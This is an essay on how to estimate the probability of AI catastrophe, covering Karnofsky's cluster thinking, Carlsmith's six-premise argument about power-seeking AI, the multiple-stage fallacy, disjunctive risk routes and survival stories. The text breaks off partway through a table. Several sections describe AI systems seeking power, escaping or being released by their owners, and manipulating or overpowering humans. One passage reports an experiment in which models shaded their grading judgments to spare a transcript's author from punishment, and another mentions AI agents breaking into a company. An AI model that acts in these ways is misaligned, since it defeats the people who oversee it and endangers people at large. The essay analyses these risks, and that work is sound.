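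Nick Beckstead, another former GiveWell employee, argued that a very important consideration should be able to outweigh more certain ones. Suppose all the arguments against an action are that it would be weird, rude, or against company policy, but someone can imagine how not taking it could cause a nuclear meltdown. He wanted a method that would let the possibility of a meltdown determine the choice. He also worried that GiveWell's criteria could make a well-run opera charity look too competitive with an average vaccination charity.

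Karnofsky answered that an argument's certainty limits how much weight it can have but doesn't determine the weight by itself. An extremely uncertain argument can matter only a little, but a moderately certain one can matter a lot if it concerns something very important. This handles the opera charity case, because it is fairly certain that vaccines do more good than operas. It handles the meltdown case only if the story is at least moderately certain, and "I can imagine a way" doesn't sound that certain. People often disagree in the same way about whether to act on a speculative argument for AI catastrophe. They may agree that the stakes are enormous but disagree about whether the argument is solid enough for the stakes to count in full.

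### The formal version

Karnofsky (2014) tried to express the idea mathematically in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, but warned that the result might be badly flawed. He starts with two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a company he knows little about goes public, which he cautiously gives a 50% chance. Both have an expected value of $50, but he wants the coin's $50 to count for more when weighed against opposing considerations.

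So he gives each model two numbers. One is its estimate *e* of the value of an action, and the other is the spread *u*, the standard deviation of what the estimate might become if he improved the model. If the possible values follow normal distributions and the models are uncorrelated, the combined estimate for two models is

(*e*₁/*u*₁² + *e*₂/*u*₂²) ÷ (1/*u*₁² + 1/*u*₂²).

A model with ten times the spread therefore gets a hundredth of the weight. This limits the influence of wild claims, because their estimates usually have large spreads. If an estimate and its spread both grow tenfold, the term *e*/*u*² becomes ten times smaller.

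Beckstead tested the formula on two models, one with an estimate of 1,000 and a spread of 10, and the other with an estimate of 10,000 and a spread of 100. The combined estimate is 11 ÷ 0.0101, or about 1,089. Beckstead thought the second model should dominate, putting the answer near 10,000, because under that model the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. Karnofsky found 1,089 reasonable, because a value near 10,000 is much less likely under the first model than a value near 1,000 is under the second. He thought the case seemed strange because the two distributions hardly overlap.

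Beckstead seems to have the stronger argument. The figure of 1,089 is about 9 standard deviations above one model's estimate and 89 below the other's, so it is practically impossible under either model. Each model's standard deviation is 1% of its estimate, so if we measured uncertainty in percentages, the models would get equal weight and the combined figure would be about 3,200. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also commented on the post, argued that when two confident models disagree this much, we should conclude that one is badly wrong and re-examine the assumptions.

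Beckstead suggested averaging the models' estimates, weighted by the probability that each model is the right one. With this method, an answer of 1,089 implies a probability of only 1% for the model with the higher estimate. A probability of 10% would raise the answer to 1,900. Karnofsky replied that this method is right for rival models of which only one can be true, but that in practice people's models are usually overlapping ways of looking at the same thing.

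The limit works better in a case that Karnofsky made up with Jacob Steinhardt's help. Alice is thinking of putting $1,000 into her friend Bob's plan for a new smartphone operating system. She guesses that Bob has a 1 in 10,000 chance of building a company worth $20 billion, so she values her share at $20,000. The record of similar investors suggests $1,454, and the opinions of two friends suggest $500. In Karnofsky's companion page, *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014), the distribution combining these estimates has a median of $960. If the guess about Bob's company becomes absurdly optimistic, at $10⁵⁰, and equally uncertain, the median falls to $896. If the guess instead becomes more robust, so that Alice is 80% sure that her share is worth at least $10,000, the median rises to $6,569.

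Cotton-Barratt objected that these figures are medians, whereas an expected value is a mean. Karnofsky then gave the means, which are $5,289 for the original case, $5,310 for the absurd guess and $11,674 for the robust one. The absurd guess makes little difference on either measure, but the choice of measure affects Alice's decision. Going by the median of $960, she would lose a little on her $1,000, but going by the mean of $5,289, she should invest. Karnofsky says the means are unrealistically high because he chose distributions with extremely long tails, and he added a note about this to the supplement.

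GiveWell's own calculations use a simpler correction. People who choose the option with the highest estimate tend to choose one they have overestimated, which is known as the *optimizer's curse*. According to Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Karnofsky seemed to favour Bayesian adjustments for such errors, but acknowledged serious difficulties in making them formally. GiveWell's staff explain in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that they mostly deal with the problem by adjusting the main inputs sceptically, and that they plan to check more routinely how much the results depend on each input. These sceptical adjustments resemble the sequence thinker's cuts to Charity A.

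### What sequence thinking is good for

Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking even more than it needs more cluster thinking. He recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for making the final choice. He thinks most people stay much too close to conventional wisdom, and that a chain of reasoning can show where the facts lead if we ignore what everybody else believes. He had resisted several ideas, including some effective altruists' worries about global catastrophes, because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. He later decided that the people behind these ideas had researched them much more thoroughly than he had realised.

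Sequence thinking is also easier to discuss. The reader who disagreed with Hanson about cryonics could say which steps he rejected and by how much. Karnofsky says that GiveWell's estimates of cost per life saved have probably been more useful for getting its staff to examine their views than for ranking charities. He has noticed that people who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but come to understand it deeply, while cluster thinkers have sensible opinions from the start and improve less with study.

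He is less sure that explicit models protect people from bias. A model of a very uncertain subject is full of guesses, and someone who wants a particular conclusion can often choose the guesses that lead to it. Helen Toner, who commented on the post, and Beckstead worried that cluster thinking also makes it easy to rationalise.

### How this differs from Sinick's method

Karnofsky lists Sinick's many weak arguments among the ideas that overlap with his own. Sinick's method gives a degree of confidence in a claim, such as his 90% for the claim about quantitative degrees. Cluster thinking, however, is a rule for decisions and need not give a probability. The cluster thinker who chose Charity A never worked out how likely space colonisation is. Karnofsky compares this to being offered Apple shares at half the market price. A buyer can be confident it is a good deal without knowing the probability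 that the shares will reach any particular price.

In the same way, a donor can decide to pay for AI safety work without deciding whether the probability of AI catastrophe is 2% or 50%. Karnofsky accepts the rule of thumb that people should take precautions against the worst threats they can think of, and he had long considered the prevention of global catastrophes a promising cause. But we can infer little about the probability from the donor's decision, since the rule applies even when nobody can estimate the risk precisely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risk from AI, sees the cause differently, and asked Karnofsky to add at the end of the supplement that it believes it is working on a high-probability risk.

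Cluster thinking also limits how much weight an uncertain perspective can have, whereas simple Bayesian addition does not. Suppose an argument for AI catastrophe appears to have a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Multiplying the odds by that ratio raises a probability of 10% to 99%. A cluster thinker who found the argument shaky would not let it move their estimate that far.

In his supplement, Karnofsky derives the limit from Bayesian reasoning itself, so the two methods are closer in principle than this suggests. A very uncertain estimate, however large, hardly changes a reasonable starting view. Unnoticed mistakes limit likelihood ratios in the same way. An argument's real likelihood ratio is at most 5 if clever people could make an equally convincing argument for one false claim in five, even if the ratio seems to be 1,000 or a million. Such an argument can raise a probability of 10% to no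 more than 36%.

Someone who follows Sinick would multiply several such ratios if the arguments were independent, and three of them would bring the probability to 93%. They could then multiply this probability by the billions of lives at stake. A cluster thinker also gains confidence when several perspectives agree, but limits how much the size of the stakes can count when estimates of it are uncertain.

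### Cluster thinking in debates about AI policy

People who work on AI risk have used the terms to describe a dispute about partial successes. After an effective altruism conference, one participant wrote on an online forum that people there often dismissed a policy or technical success because it wouldn't matter without some other, harder success. The participant thought the harder effort might well fail, but could imagine the easier success mattering a great deal anyway, and called this a disagreement between sequence thinking and cluster thinking.

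Another participant, a sceptic, couldn't see what was inconsistent with sequence thinking here. A story about how a policy could help is another causal path, which a sequence thinker can add to the model. A third person replied that sequence thinkers tend to draw models with too few paths, and so wrongly conclude that one step is necessary and another useless. The sceptic answered that the terms were changing meaning. Karnofsky contrasts using one model with weighing the conclusions of several, which has nothing to do with overlooking a path that somebody has already described. The sceptic also suspected that the evidence for sequence thinkers' bad record was mostly impressions.

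The sceptic is right about the definitions. Both sides in the dispute about partial successes could state their positions within a single model. They would still disagree about whether the policy helps when the harder thing fails, which is a question about AI policy that can't be resolved by either style of thinking. People who prefer single models may still tend to oversimplify them, but nobody in the exchange offered evidence of this.

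*Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, has better names for this disagreement. A wall becomes more useful with each brick, whereas half a bridge is useless. The post's example of bridge thinking is MIRI, which asks for an international treaty because it believes anything less would not be enough. Its example of wall thinking is the author's own work on standards for testing AI systems, which he expects to be broadly helpful, though he has no complete story of how it saves the world. In the comments, the author agreed that the right picture depends on how much a little more effort reduces the risk from where we are now. He added that one could need bridge thinking until researchers had built good enough tools for understanding AI systems, and wall thinking after that.

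People can also respond by making plans that still work if some of their conditions fail. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* calls for more of these plans and gives Google's safety plan as a partial example. Google tries to keep a model from pursuing harmful goals, but it also considers how to limit the damage if the model does. A sequence thinker could have come up with this plan by asking what happens if the first safeguard fails.

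*tlevin's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a habit much closer to what Karnofsky meant. To make a decision, tlevin scored all the considerations in a spreadsheet rather than look for one argument that would settle the matter. When somebody new offered an opinion, tlevin checked whether the spreadsheet already included the argument. If it did, tlevin might raise its score from 4 to 5 because the person was persuasive, but sometimes left it unchanged.

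## A single chain of premises for AI catastrophe

In tlevin's spreadsheet, no single consideration is necessary for the final decision. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, instead made one argument in which every step is necessary, explicit and assigned a probability. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is probably the fullest example of a chain of premises for AI catastrophe.

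### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's worry is that AI systems will try to gain and keep power over people in ways nobody intended, because power would help them reach almost any objective. He considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And their models of the world are accurate enough to represent what they could do with power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument is that by 2070:

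1. *Timelines.* It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. *Incentives.* People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. *Alignment difficulty.* It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. *High-impact failures.* Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
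5. *Disempowerment.* Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. *Catastrophe.* This loss of power will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each percentage is a *conditional probability*, the probability that the premise is true if all the earlier ones are. Multiplying them in order gives running products of 65%, 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and 5.1%, the last of which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

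He found it especially hard to judge how difficult alignment would be. Developers select AI systems by how well they behave on some measurable test, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives, so he expected a completely safe system to be very hard to build. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. He thought that selecting strongly against power-seeking during training might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems early.

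Carlsmith put high-impact failures no higher than 65%, partly because he expected people to see smaller accidents first and take warning. He put disempowerment no higher than 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regarded the 5% as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two, since AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true. The estimate excludes catastrophes in which AI doesn't seek power, such as those in which it gives too much power to the wrong people. In May 2022 he added a note to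 the report raising his estimate to more than 10%.

### How far the product moves

Six premises at 50% each give an overall probability of 1.6%. At 80% each the result is 26%, at 90% it is 53%, and at 95% it is 74%. The result doubles between 80% and 90%, yet few people could say which of those two figures matches their confidence in a claim about the year 2070.

Carlsmith could have doubled his estimate without changing his mind much about any premise. Raising the probability of each of the first five by about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, would have taken the estimate from 5% to 10%.

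### The multiple-stage fallacy

Small errors matter less if some are too high and others too low, but Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* argues that they usually make the final probability too low. His example is a forecast by Nate Silver, whom Karnofsky cites as a model of good forecasting. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1 in 64.

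When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, on the reference site Arbital, makes the criticism more carefully. Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance, because many people were surprised. His mistake was to imply that someone who had just watched Trump win four times should still expect him to struggle.

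Yudkowsky describes three errors in estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. First, people use the probability each stage seems to have today instead of its probability given that all the earlier stages have happened. Even people who know this rule find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for a surprise they have only imagined. Second, people overlook ways to reach the outcome that skip a listed stage. Third, they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make the final probability as low as they like by listing more stages.

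A made-up example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 12.5%. But suppose all three depend on how hard it is to give AI systems the goals we intend, which is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each thing has a 90% chance of going wrong, and if it is easy, a 10% chance. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three go wrong is now 36.5%. The correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 82% and 89%, because each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard.

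Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected to the word "fallacy." Multiplying conditional probabilities is a rule of probability theory, and calling it a fallacy lets a critic dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. One commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting competition, who said that the top forecasters there broke questions into stages all the time. Yudkowsky identified common mistakes in using a valid method, and a critic still has to show that a particular estimate contains them.

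### Soares on Carlsmith's numbers

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made this criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about *n* steps end up with a total probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, so Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

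Carlsmith anticipated the objection that splitting the argument into more premises lowers the total probability, and included a three-premise version. In it he put timelines at 65%, alignment difficulty at 35% and a catastrophic loss of power at 20%. The total is about 5%, as with six premises, whereas it should have risen if the number of premises had determined the answer. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his probabilities consistent.

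Soares gave the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly put numbers on all six, he got a lower total, 69%, even though he was on guard against the error. He suspected that both totals were too low.

The gap was larger among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reports that the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of them about each of his premises and about all six together. Multiplying their median answers for the separate premises gives about 0.2%, but their answer for all six together was 1%. Medians don't have to multiply exactly, but a fivefold gap is what we would expect if people don't adjust their estimates for the later premises enough. The gap doesn't show which figure is closer to the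 truth.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some conclusions do require many separate things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it makes sense to multiply three small probabilities. The skill is in dividing an argument into as many steps as it really has. If one underlying fact drives several premises, he said, that fact should be its own premise. In the made-up example, that means first asking whether alignment is hard and then what follows in each case.

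He thought the argument about AI has at least three separate parts: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a serious problem, and people fail to solve it. He saw no obvious reason for the difficulty of alignment to be connected with when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. But he agreed that a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely to end in total disempowerment than he had estimated, and he was considering raising the probability he gave that premise.

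Soares also thought that Carlsmith should have built the chain for survival rather than catastrophe, because survival requires several things to go right. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raised a similar concern, that the way Carlsmith divided up the risk made readers' estimates too low.

Most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% has little to do with the fallacy. Soares's higher probability for timelines accounts for a factor of 1.3, alignment difficulty for 2.7, and the loss of power for almost 5.

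This last factor comes largely from a disagreement about accidents, which a better understanding of probability won't settle. Soares thought an AI system capable of a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to capable of killing everyone, so there would be few warnings. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. Covid-19 cost trillions, he said, and he was sure that governments would not respond by banning gain-of-function research, which deliberately makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had provoked strong reactions.

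### Premises that nobody lists

A chain can also be too short. Carlsmith warned that using very few premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, may hide how many things have to be true. For example, someone might find a vivid story about how AI kills everyone 95% convincing but, when asked separately about four conditions the story needs, give each 90%, which multiplies to 66%.

The multiple-stage fallacy and this mistake both arise because people's probabilities change with how a question is divided up. A long list of premises tends to make a conclusion look less likely, and a short one tends to make it look more likely. It helps to estimate the conclusion's probability both directly and by multiplying through the premises, then think about why the answers differ. The survey of superforecasters included a question about whether the two methods gave different answers.

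As with the cryonics estimates, overlooking a condition makes the final probability too high. If Carlsmith's chain had left out a condition that was only 50% likely given the others, and he hadn't allowed for it in his other numbers, his 5% should have been 2.5%.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is also its thesis. The LessWrong post *Book Review* explains that "it" means superintelligence, an AI more capable than humans, and that the claim applies if somebody builds it with anything close to current techniques and under anything like present conditions. The reviewer agrees with the claim but would add "probably".

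The title contains only one step, from building superintelligence to everyone's death. It moves Carlsmith's first two premises, about whether people can and want to build such systems, into the "if", and combines his other four into that one step, which now contains everything he and Soares dispute. Carlsmith's probabilities for those four premises multiply to about 10%, while Soares's figures for the same part of the argument multiply to 90%. Carlsmith might well have given a higher figure for superintelligence, which is a more demanding idea than an APS system.

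Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things, though the reviewer admits that an Anthropic experiment suggests this may be starting to happen. Researchers asked AI models to grade transcripts. When told that a negative judgment would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, the models gave positive judgments about 74% of the time. When told that a *positive* judgment would lead to punishment, and with no memory of the first exercise, they gave positive judgments only 3% of the time.

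The models' judgments depended heavily on what would happen to someone else. This is wanting an outcome in a loose sense, but the goal lasted no longer than the task, and sparing an author from punishment is very different from seeking power. The experiment supports part of the missing premise, but it does not show whether AI systems will develop lasting goals of their own.

Critics make a similar complaint in the discussion of *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. The book relies largely on an analogy with evolution to show that AI systems will end up with strange and unpredictable goals, and the critics wanted it to address how evolution differs from AI training. One commenter thought the detailed arguments might be in the book's online appendices.

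Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who wrote the post, also multiplied probabilities to reach his own estimate. He considered whether ordinary training would leave AI systems badly misaligned, whether further alignment work would fail too, and whether people would ignore the warning signs. The result was low. A commenter on a reply to the post takes it to be 2.6%, and defended it as close to the 5% median in a large survey of AI researchers, a figure that doubled in the next survey. Bentham's Bulldog still thought that AI would probably bring serious challenges and that countries should cooperate to meet them.

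Max Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, accusing Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy. He agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but said people can tell themselves they are conditioning on the earlier stages when they aren't. He also thought the estimate missed alternative paths to catastrophe and ways several safeguards could fail together.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that once Trump had passed the early stages, he was very likely to pass the rest. In his view, the steps to AI catastrophe aren't linked this closely, because if ordinary training fails to align AI systems, further work on alignment could still reasonably succeed.

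He was right to ask whether the steps have a common cause, but they do seem to have one. If ordinary training fails, we learn that alignment is harder than he hoped, and this should lower our confidence in the further work. But if better conditioning raised the probabilities of two of his steps by half, his total would only go from 2.6% to about 6%. Reaching 90% would take a factor of about 35, so the fallacy alone can't explain the gap between his estimate and the book's, which must also come from different views about AI itself.

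The charge of a hidden premise came up again in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei still took the danger seriously, warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be ready for it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*).

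But he also criticised the theoretical reasoning behind some fears of AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On The Adolescence of Technology* defended him against the accusation that he had attacked a strawman, quoting him on "one of the most important hidden assumptions", where he thinks practical evidence has diverged from simple theory.

Refuting an assumption weakens the argument for catastrophe only if the argument needs that assumption. If it does, the assumption belongs in the chain as a premise with its own probability, which evidence from existing AI systems can lower. If people can reach the same conclusion without the assumption, refuting it shows only that some of them argued badly.

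### What separate premises make possible

Carlsmith had wanted this sort of criticism. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls that he and his colleagues wrote for a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust Open Philanthropy's staff, and hoped that such a person would either be persuaded or be able to tell them where they were going wrong. (Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025, but says he is much more worried about misalignment than its typical employee.) Reviewers of his report filled in a survey, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that asked for a rough probability for each premise.

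The superforecasters' answers, which they last updated in May 2023, show what this achieves.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters' total was 1% and Carlsmith's was 5%, but the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. The product of the first four premises is 10% for them and 14% for him, so they nearly agreed on the chance that power-seeking AI would do a trillion dollars of damage. They mainly disagreed about whether such damage would lead to permanent disempowerment, which Carlsmith thought would happen in 40% of cases and the superforecasters in 5%.

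They also disagreed about whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of ethics. The definition of AI catastrophe used here already includes a permanent loss of human control, so this premise isn't needed. Multiplying the probabilities of the remaining premises gives 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters. He wasn't persuaded by the arguments in their reviews, and he didn't know how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future. But both sides could identify the premise that mattered most and look for evidence about whether people can contain a large AI failure.

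Other researchers have presented evidence on individual premises or objections to them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument into claims, such as that some misaligned systems will seek power, and matches them to Carlsmith's premises in an appendix. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* criticises mathematical results meant to support instrumental convergence, on which Carlsmith's account of power-seeking depends. When OpenAI agents broke into another company in 2026, this provided evidence about how difficult alignment is, but not much about whether a much larger failure would become permanent.

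How much new evidence changes the total depends on which premise it bears on. Suppose a finding has a likelihood ratio of 3 for Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty and no bearing on the others. It raises that premise from 40% to 67%, and the total from 5% to 8.6%. Applying the ratio directly to the conclusion would wrongly give 14%. Even proof that alignment is difficult would raise the total only to about 13%, because the other five premises would be just as uncertain.

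Evidence against a premise has no such limit, and completely refuting one of the six would reduce the product to zero. The risk would not fall to zero, because Carlsmith's premises don't cover every way AI could take power. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith said he would worry a lot less, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one of his premises was false. Soares put more weight on unexpected paths to catastrophe, so he would have had less reason to be reassured.

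## Several reasons and several routes

The unexpected paths that worried Soares are ways a catastrophe could happen. People can easily confuse a list of such ways with a list of reasons to expect a catastrophe, but the two require different calculations.

Suppose a family wonders whether their cellar will flood this winter. The river could rise, or a pipe could burst. These are *routes*, or ways the flood could happen. A forecast of heavy rain, a high reading on the river gauge and sandbags outside the neighbours' door are *reasons* to expect a flood, and all three concern the same route, the river.

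Routes combine as a union, which is the probability that at least one of them happens:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If the river has a 10% chance of flooding the cellar and the pipe has an independent 5% chance, the chance that the cellar floods is 14.5%. The total is always at least the probability of the most likely route and at most the sum of the probabilities of all the routes. Independent reasons to expect the same route combine by multiplying their likelihood ratios. If the three signs were independent and each had a ratio of 2, they would raise the river's probability from 10% to 47% and leave the pipe's at 5%. The neighbours have probably heard the forecast too, so the signs are not independent and the true figure for the river is lower than 47%.

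Some reasons to worry don't identify a route to catastrophe. If an experienced insurer suddenly raises the family's premium, the family has some reason to worry but doesn't know how the water will get in. Expert opinion about AI is similar. The median estimates that AI Impacts cites for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment are often between 0.4% and 5%. These estimates are evidence if the experts know something, though AI Impacts notes that none of the groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. But expert opinion is not itself a way for a catastrophe to happen, so a 5% estimate from experts shouldn't be added to the chances of specific dangers.

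### What the list of ten contains

AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* separates disaster scenarios from the arguments that suggest them. In the most discussed scenario, AI agents with bad goals take control of the future. The post with the ten arguments mixes scenarios and arguments, and AI Impacts admits in a footnote that the arguments often neither point to independent scenarios nor use independent evidence. For example, the comparison with a smarter species and the argument about competent agents with bad goals both describe AI systems taking control from people. Terrorists using AI to develop weapons would be a separate route.

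In a comment under the post, Young described a survey question he had in mind: what probability would readers give to catastrophe if they had seen only one of the arguments? He preferred this to asking for likelihood ratios because he thought the ratios were not conditionally independent. But the answers to his question are no easier to combine. If a reader answers 10% for each of ten arguments and has the same danger in mind each time, the total is still 10%. If the reader has a different, independent danger in mind for each argument, the total is 65%.

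The distinction also affects what people should do. A flood wall protects against the river, which all three signs are about, but not against the pipe. With AI, a precaution against one route can even make another more likely. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties. This makes some dangers less likely, but it could help a few people concentrate power, which is a reason to spread AI more widely.

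### Routes that overlap or work together

In the usual story of an AI takeover, researchers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as humans across most kinds of thinking. The AGI then becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics object that this story is very specific, and that every detail makes it less probable. Kaj Sotala agreed with them, so he looked for alternatives to each detail, as he explains in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018).

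An AI system might not need to be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe if it were good enough at a few crucial things, such as manipulating people, hacking or biological warfare. It might not need to escape either. Its owners could release it because they wanted to make money, because they trusted it, or because they were dying and had nothing to lose. Or it could officially remain a company's adviser while nobody dared to go against its advice.

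Most of these alternatives are different ways for the same step to happen. If an AI system has a 20% chance of escaping and an independent 30% chance of being set free by its owners, the chance that it gets loose is 44%. The second route makes catastrophe more likely, but the AI must still have bad goals and the ability to act on them.

Alternatives can also overlap. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humans, which are not mutually exclusive. For example, an AI system that gained power gradually might later find a way to gain much more of it quickly. If each of the four has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 40% if no two ever happen together, 34% if they are independent, and 10% if they always happen together.

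Some of Sotala's scenarios also fall short of AI catastrophe, because he sets a lower threshold of ten million deaths. In one, many fairly weak AI systems turn on people early because each expects a stronger rival to act first, and they do enormous damage before people contain them. He thinks such a disaster could lead to extinction by weakening the institutions that would have to control the next AI system. Only the cases that do lead to extinction belong in the total.

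Adding up routes can also make the risk look too small. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" path, on which AI gradually weakens economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. If none of these harms could cause the collapse alone, someone who asked about each one separately would put the chance of catastrophe at nearly zero every time, and the combined estimate would be nearly zero too. A risk model is *conjunctive* if the disaster needs all its conditions and *disjunctive* if any one is enough. Real disasters often mix the two. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the general form of a mixed model, in which a disaster happens if two conditions both hold or if a third one does.

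### Does survival need everything to go right?

Soares (2022) thinks catastrophe is disjunctive for a different reason. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. When people asked Soares how he could be so confident that humanity would hit such a narrow target, he answered that survival is the narrow target, because so many things have to go right. A leading organisation must have a workable plan for using AGI to keep the world safe, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. Managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology.

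If survival needs all of these, a single failure is enough for ruin. With three independent requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met, the chance of survival is 12.5%. Soares had criticised Carlsmith for making catastrophe look improbable by multiplying many steps, and he saw that readers could accuse him of doing the same to survival. He agreed that the requirements are correlated, since a society competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. So the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists.

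This correlation can greatly change the estimate. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of being competent. If it is competent, it has a 95% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, and otherwise it has a 30% chance of meeting each. The chance of meeting all ten and surviving is then about 6%. Treating the requirements as independent and multiplying their overall chances would give 0.004%. Soares was still pessimistic, because he saw few signs of such competence.

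He also conceded that the requirements partly trade off against one another. For example, a good enough technical solution might make up for poor management, in which case good management isn't strictly necessary.

A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares had assumed, without saying so, that an early AI system that turned against people would almost certainly defeat them. If such a system has only a 60% chance of winning, the 87.5% in the example with three requirements falls to 52.5%. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the assumption by arguing that evolution never selected human brains for doing science, and that the program AlphaGo Zero needed only about 72 hours of practice against itself to surpass 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go. He called this a strong hint, though not proof, that machines could similarly surpass people in the physical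 sciences.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a related claim, that AGI would have many advantages, including speed, any one of which would let it quickly outperform humans. This disjunctive argument supports a single premise, and makes it more probable if the advantages are real. But an AI system that outperforms human scientists still has to defeat humans who have armies and control its electricity supply.

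### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne also look at survival, but they give it several routes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise is false, which could happen in four ways:

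- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems emerge, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any systems that do aim to destroy us.

One success is enough. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first story fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through all four. In a footnote to the preprint, Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on an island to which two companies might send a boat. What matters about the second company is the chance that it sends a boat if the first one doesn't. (If a storm kept the first boat in port, that chance is probably low.)

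They work out the result for several imaginary people, whose probabilities for each story are as follows.

| Survival story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
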